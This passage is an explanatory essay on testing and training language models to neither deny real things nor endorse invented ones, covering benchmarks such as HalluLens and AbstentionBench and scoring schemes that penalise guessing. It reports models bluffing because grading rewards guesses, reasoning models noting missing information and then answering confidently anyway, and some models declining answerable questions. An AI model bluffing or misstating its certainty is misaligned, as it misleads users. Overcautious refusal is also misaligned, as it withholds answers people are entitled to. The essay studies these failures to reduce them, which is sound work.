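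3I/ATLAS poses the reverse problem. An ATLAS survey telescope in Chile discovered this comet on 1 July 2025. It was the third known visitor from outside the solar system, after 'Oumuamua in 2017 and Borisov in 2019. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), Google's documents list a January 2025 cutoff for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. If that date is right, neither model could have learned about the comet in training, although people were still using both a year after its discovery.

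Such a model could still infer much from the name. "I" marks an interstellar object, 3 is the next number after Borisov's, and ATLAS is a real survey that has found many comets. But anyone who knew the naming rule could have made up "3I/ATLAS" in early 2025, months before any comet had that name, so a well-formed name makes the claim plausible without confirming it. Without search, the model should say that it knows of two interstellar objects, that a third may have been found since its cutoff, and that the Minor Planet Center would list it.

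A model asked about 3I/ATLAS also shouldn't describe an older comet named ATLAS instead, since dozens of comets are named after the survey. If the user adds that 3I/ATLAS is an alien spacecraft, as some people suggested in 2025, that is a separate claim and would need far stronger evidence than a name in a catalogue.

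## Testing and training a model to avoid both errors

A chatbot that denied the existence of the real comet 3I/ATLAS would lose no points on a test that covers only invented comets. To find out whether a model avoids both false denials and false endorsements, a developer has to ask about real things too, and count denials, withheld answers and endorsements separately.

### Four groups of questions

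| Group | Example | Good reply without search | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented things | Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival | Withhold, or deny if the model would know a real one | False endorsement |
| Rare real things | A village festival with one web page | Withhold, or confirm if the model recalls it | False denial |
| Famous real things | The Cannes Film Festival | Confirm | Needless withholding |
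| Real things from after the cutoff | 3I/ATLAS, for a model with a January 2025 cutoff | Withhold | False denial |

The invented group should include events the model ought to deny, such as a war between France and Spain in 2015, so that a model that never denies anything loses points. It should also include invented events from after the cutoff, so that a model can't score well by believing anything recent.

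Suppose two models take a test with 100 invented things and 200 real ones that neither recognises, some rare and some recent. The models reply as follows.

| Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, denied | 95 | 25 |
| Invented, withheld | 0 | 70 |
| Invented, endorsed | 5 | 5 |
| Real, denied | 150 | 10 |
| Real, withheld | 0 | 150 |
| Real, confirmed | 50 | 40 |

Both models score 95% on a test with only the invented things. On the real things, Model A falsely denies 75% and Model B 5%. Of Model A's 245 total denials, 150 (61%) are wrong.

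With the ordinary penalties used earlier (5 for a false denial, 10 for a false endorsement and 1 for withholding), Model A loses 800 points and Model B loses 320. A model that always withheld would lose only 300, even though nobody would want to use it. The test therefore needs to include famous things. If it included 200 of them, the model that always withholds would lose another 200 points, while Model B would lose no more if it confirmed them all.

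The groups also have to be large. If a model makes ten false denials in 200 questions, its measured rate is 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

### What HalluLens counts as right

*HalluLens* uses a language model to judge replies about invented species, medicines, businesses and products. For species, the judge is told to decide "whether the AI believes the species exists or not", so "There is no such animal" and "I don't recognise that name" would both pass. The examples of passing replies are mostly cautious. In one, the AI finds nothing on *Roncus basilice* and suggests a misspelling or a less common term. But the judge doesn't have to distinguish such replies from flat denials, so Model A and Model B would get the same score.

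HalluLens also has 5,000 questions about real things, which a model writes from Wikipedia pages at ten levels of difficulty. The judge gets different instructions for these, under which a chatbot that tries to correct the user's question has not abstained. In one example, a chatbot was asked which team the cyclist Anna van der Breggen joined in 2014, and it replied that she hadn't joined a team that year that marked a turning point. The judge has to treat this as an answer and compare it with the one from Wikipedia, so a false denial would count as a hallucination. But the published scores combine false denials with every other kind of wrong answer, so they don't show how often each model denied something real.

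They do show how misleading the invented names would be on their own.

| Model | Invented things accepted | Wikipedia questions declined | Wikipedia questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 53% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83% | 1% | 24% |

Llama 3.1 8B declined most questions about real things, although it looks careful in the first column. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o accepted similar shares of the invented things, but Claude declined far more questions about real ones, so the two rates don't always rise and fall together. All these models date from 2024.

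HalluLens calls every declined Wikipedia question a "false refusal", assuming that the answer was in the training text. That seems too harsh. A model may be unable to recall a fact it was trained on, and in that case declining is better than guessing.

HalluLens leaves out events after the training cutoff because it defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the training text or the prompt, and treats mistakes caused by outdated knowledge as a separate problem. By this definition, ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture might not be a hallucination. The distinction helps developers find the cause of an error, but both kinds of error mislead the user.

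### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions contain a false premise, and others concern facts that may have changed since the model's training. The rest have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or leave out essential information, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine.

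They count a reply as abstention if it avoids answering directly, for example by admitting ignorance, adding caveats or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. "There is no such festival" seems to qualify. That is fine if the festival is made up, but a chatbot could also deny a real, recent event and perhaps still get credit for abstaining.

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would get 100%. They also measured *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it was generally high. So these models didn't often abstain on the answerable questions, but those questions aren't a separate set about rare real names.

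The models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all old now. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on one set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. On FreshQA, the set about changing facts, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less when their information was out of date.

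A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That may be accurate enough to compare models that differ widely, but not to measure a rare error. If a judge mislabelled 12% of denials and 12% of other replies, a model that denied 5% of real things would appear to deny about 16%.

### Net scores and system cards

AA-Omniscience tests models without web access on difficult factual questions about 41 topics. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining a question scores zero for that question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, gives that model a net score of 0.49 on the public questions. This is higher than Claude Opus 4.8's score and lower than the two Mythos models' scores.

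Models with the same net score can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. A model could reach 0.49 by answering 49% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering all of them and getting about a quarter wrong. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher. If these are percentage points, the share of questions Opus 5 declined was 17 points lower, and it gave roughly one more wrong answer for every two more correct ones.

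The benchmark has no invented group, and it sorts replies only into correct, incorrect and abstained. A false denial would count as "incorrect", along with every other error, or as "abstained" if the grader were lenient.

The five tests in the system card's honesty section include no questions about invented people, products or events. The closest test involves a command-line tool that Opus 5 hasn't seen in training. A simulated colleague supplies a command that wouldn't have worked and asks for something similar. Opus 5 nearly always read the documentation first, as Anthropic wanted, and scored close to the maximum. But Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 may be better at checking documents than at admitting doubt when it has none to check.

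Another test in the card has the same weakness as a test with only invented names. In it, the model investigates a failing computer job, and the right decision is always to leave the machines alone. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 there because it was more hesitant to act in general, not because it investigated more thoroughly.

### When "invented" is only a guess

A test can also mark a right answer wrong if something it treats as invented is real. Jung and Gonen treated a name as nonexistent if it didn't appear in Dolma, an open collection of documents. They searched for exact matches in four capitalization patterns, so they would have missed anything that Dolma mentions only under another spelling or in another language. Their later web search suggested that about 5% of a sample of the names were real.

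The label means more for OLMo-7B, which they also tested, because its developers trained it on the same version of Dolma. An exact name missing from Dolma was therefore also missing from the model's initial training, though the thing it names may still exist.

The HalluLens benchmark checked its invented medicine names against a list of 250,000 drugs. Its instructions for judging replies about invented medicines include an example reply that describes Acivir Cream as an antiviral treatment, which the judge should mark as a sign that the chatbot believes the product exists. Acivir is a real antiviral brand sold in India. If the name came from the invented set, the test would have penalised the chatbot for a correct answer.

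Such mistakes do more damage if a test rewards denial. If 5 of 100 "invented" festivals are real, a model that denies all 100 gets full marks despite making five false denials. A model that withholds judgment on all 100 also gets full marks, and deserves them, because withholding judgment is reasonable whether or not an obscure festival exists. A test should therefore require a denial only when the evidence against a claim is very strong, as it is for an asteroid with an impossible designation.

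The invented names should also be as hard to spot as possible. Two people rated names from PhantomBench alongside rare real ones. They found the invented festivals, elections and other particular things about as plausible as the real ones but less specific. A model could use this vagueness to spot the fakes and so score better than it would if they were more specific.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

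The best-known explanation of why models bluff comes from the September 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. Most tests give nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. For example, a model that is only 1% sure of a birthday has an expected score of 0.01 if it guesses and zero if it admits ignorance.

A model that guesses when unsure will rank higher than one with the same knowledge that declines to answer, if the benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scale suggests that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers use benchmark rankings to choose training data, methods and finished models, so models keep guessing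 even if a better method for reducing hallucinations is available.

They therefore doubt that more hallucination tests would help much. A model's developers need high scores on the main benchmarks and won't give up points there for a good result on a specialised one. Web search doesn't change the incentive, because a model whose search fails still scores better by guessing.

### A penalty stated in advance

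Their remedy is to put a *confidence target*, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, for example, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper printed 2 as the penalty for 75%. The version published in Nature in April 2026 has the correct figure.)

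These penalties reverse the ranking of the two OpenAI models compared earlier. The table gives their scores per 100 SimpleQA questions, based on the error rates that Kalai and colleagues published: 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

| Cost of an error | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Declining every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
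| 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

With any penalty for errors, even the more cautious model would have scored higher by declining every question. But neither model was told about a penalty, so scoring them this way is somewhat unfair.

A later experiment did tell the models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models, with and without a simple check. For the check, the model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The figures below are percentages of all the questions when no penalty was stated. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

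| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but using it would lower every model's score in a ranking by accuracy. The researchers also tested what they call an *open rubric*, where the prompt includes the scoring rule. In that setup, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. With no penalty, they used a version that picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

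Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 points per 100 questions and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. But the models remained overconfident. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check.

The check catches a model that gives a different birthday each time, but it can miss false denials. A model that wrongly denies a recent event twice would pass, because its answers agree.

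### Criticisms and follow-ups

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be, and a good score shows only that a model can follow a stated threshold. It doesn't show that the model can judge how much caution a question about a medicine needs. Their three categories also don't include hedged answers such as "I think it was in May, but check". The basic scheme counts a reply with one small error the same as a reply with ten serious ones.

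*KGHaluBench* uses partial credit. It asks for three facts about a real person or thing and gives one point for each correct fact. A model that declines gets one point out of three, so declining scores better than answering if the model would get fewer than one fact right on average. But wrong facts don't reduce the score, so a model that answers can still gain by guessing the facts it lacks.

A more basic problem for unverified claims is that the formula penalizes all wrong answers equally, so denying a real festival is penalized as much as endorsing an invented one. If the question is whether the festival exists, a penalty of 1 also gives the model no reason to withhold an answer, because the more likely of "yes" and "no" is right at least half the time.

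Separate penalties for false endorsements and false denials would solve this. Under the ordinary losses given earlier, a model should confirm a claim only if it is at least 90% sure the claim is true, and deny it only if it is at least 80% sure the claim is false. If a right answer earns 1 point and withholding judgment earns 0, a false endorsement should therefore lose 9 points and a false denial 4. A developer could state both penalties in the prompt, and raise the penalty for a false denial on questions about medicines or emergencies.

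This works only if the grader can tell a denial from an abstention. In the formal version of the proposal, each question has a set of replies that count as abstaining. If a developer puts "there is no such festival" in that set, the grader won't penalise a false denial, and a model can avoid every penalty by denying whatever it doesn't recognise.

### Teaching a model to decline

Researchers first tried to teach models to decline by giving them examples. In 2023, Hanning Zhang and colleagues described a method called R-Tuning, and later *refusal-aware* methods follow a similar procedure:

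1. Ask the model many questions with known answers.
2. Sort the questions by whether it gets them right.
3. Write training examples in which the model answers the first group with confidence and expresses doubt about the second.
4. Train the model on these examples.

This is simple, but it has side effects. The sorting applies to one model at one time, so the examples may teach a newer model to express doubt about facts it could state correctly. A model may also learn to decline whole types of question, such as anything about a minor footballer, even when it could answer correctly. HalluLens suggests that differences in this later training may explain why Llama models declined much more often than Mistral models.

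The wording of the examples matters too. If a developer writes "there is no such species" as the correct reply to every invented name, and the real names in the training set are all well known, the model can get every example right by denying anything unfamiliar, and it would learn to behave like Model A. In a better training set, the model would say that it doesn't recognise the name, both for invented species and for rare real ones.

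### How reinforcement learning can undo caution

Many recent models get further training through *reinforcement learning*. The model generates several replies to each question, a program scores them, and the training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result.

Suppose a model tries a hard question ten times. It says "I don't know" eight times and guesses twice, and one guess is right. If training rewards only right answers, it reinforces the lucky guess and treats the eight honest replies no better than the wrong guess. Over many questions, the model learns to stop saying that it doesn't know.

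In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly increased how often it abstained on unanswerable questions, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, reduced it. They also compared two models trained for reasoning with their earlier versions. Abstention fell by 24% on average after reasoning training, even on mathematics and science. Letting the models reason for longer generally improved accuracy but made abstention worse.

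The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that information was missing and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally tell whether a problem is solvable but often don't say so. These models are old, and their developers may since have changed the rewards. But the result suggests that some of the failure comes from what training rewards rather than from an inability to detect that a question can't be answered.

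Adding unanswerable questions to the training data helps a model learn to decline them. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning could make models decline such questions more than 80% less often. When they made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for saying so, it regained much of its tendency to decline, with a small loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

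These were mathematics problems with something missing, and a careful reader can often detect the gap from the text alone. An invented festival's name contains no such clue, so performance on real questions could well suffer more.

### Rewarding doubt

A developer can also reward "I don't know" directly. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and declining scores r. If a model is right with probability p, answering averages 2p − 1, so the model should answer only when p is above (1 + r)/2. That threshold is 50% if r is 0 and 75% if r is 0.5. Raising r therefore leads to fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, a trade-off described in the 2026 paper on rewarding intellectual humility.

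Another method has the model state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025), the model gives an answer and a probability, q, that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, so it gains nothing by exaggerating or hiding its confidence. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for answers more likely to be right. The model therefore still has a reason to look for the best answer, and loses less than it would from a blanket preference for declining.

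Training a model to estimate the probability that a claim is true, such as a claim that a festival is real, and leaving the choice of reply to a separate rule could work well. The rule would have one threshold for denying and another for confirming, and the developer could change both for claims about medicines without retraining the model.

The estimate depends on the training questions, however. If half of the unfamiliar names in training are invented, the model learns that rate. Suppose it then gives a festival a 46% chance of being real. If nine in ten of the unfamiliar names that users ask about are real, the correct figure is about 88%. A model trained on too many invented names could therefore be well calibrated on its training set and still be too confident in denying what users ask about.

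Events after the cutoff are also hard to include. If a developer trains a model on questions about a new comet and rewards it for confirming the comet, the model learns about the comet, not about how to treat news it has missed. The developer can instead mix real and invented recent events, give the model no information about either, and reward it for withholding judgment on both. The developer can then test the model on events that were in neither the training text nor these exercises.

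After this training, the developer should run all four groups of questions again, with the same wording but new names. If the model endorses fewer invented things but denies more real things that are rare or recent, it may have learned only to distrust unfamiliar names. If it also withholds judgment more often on famous things, its extra caution is keeping users from getting answers it could have given.
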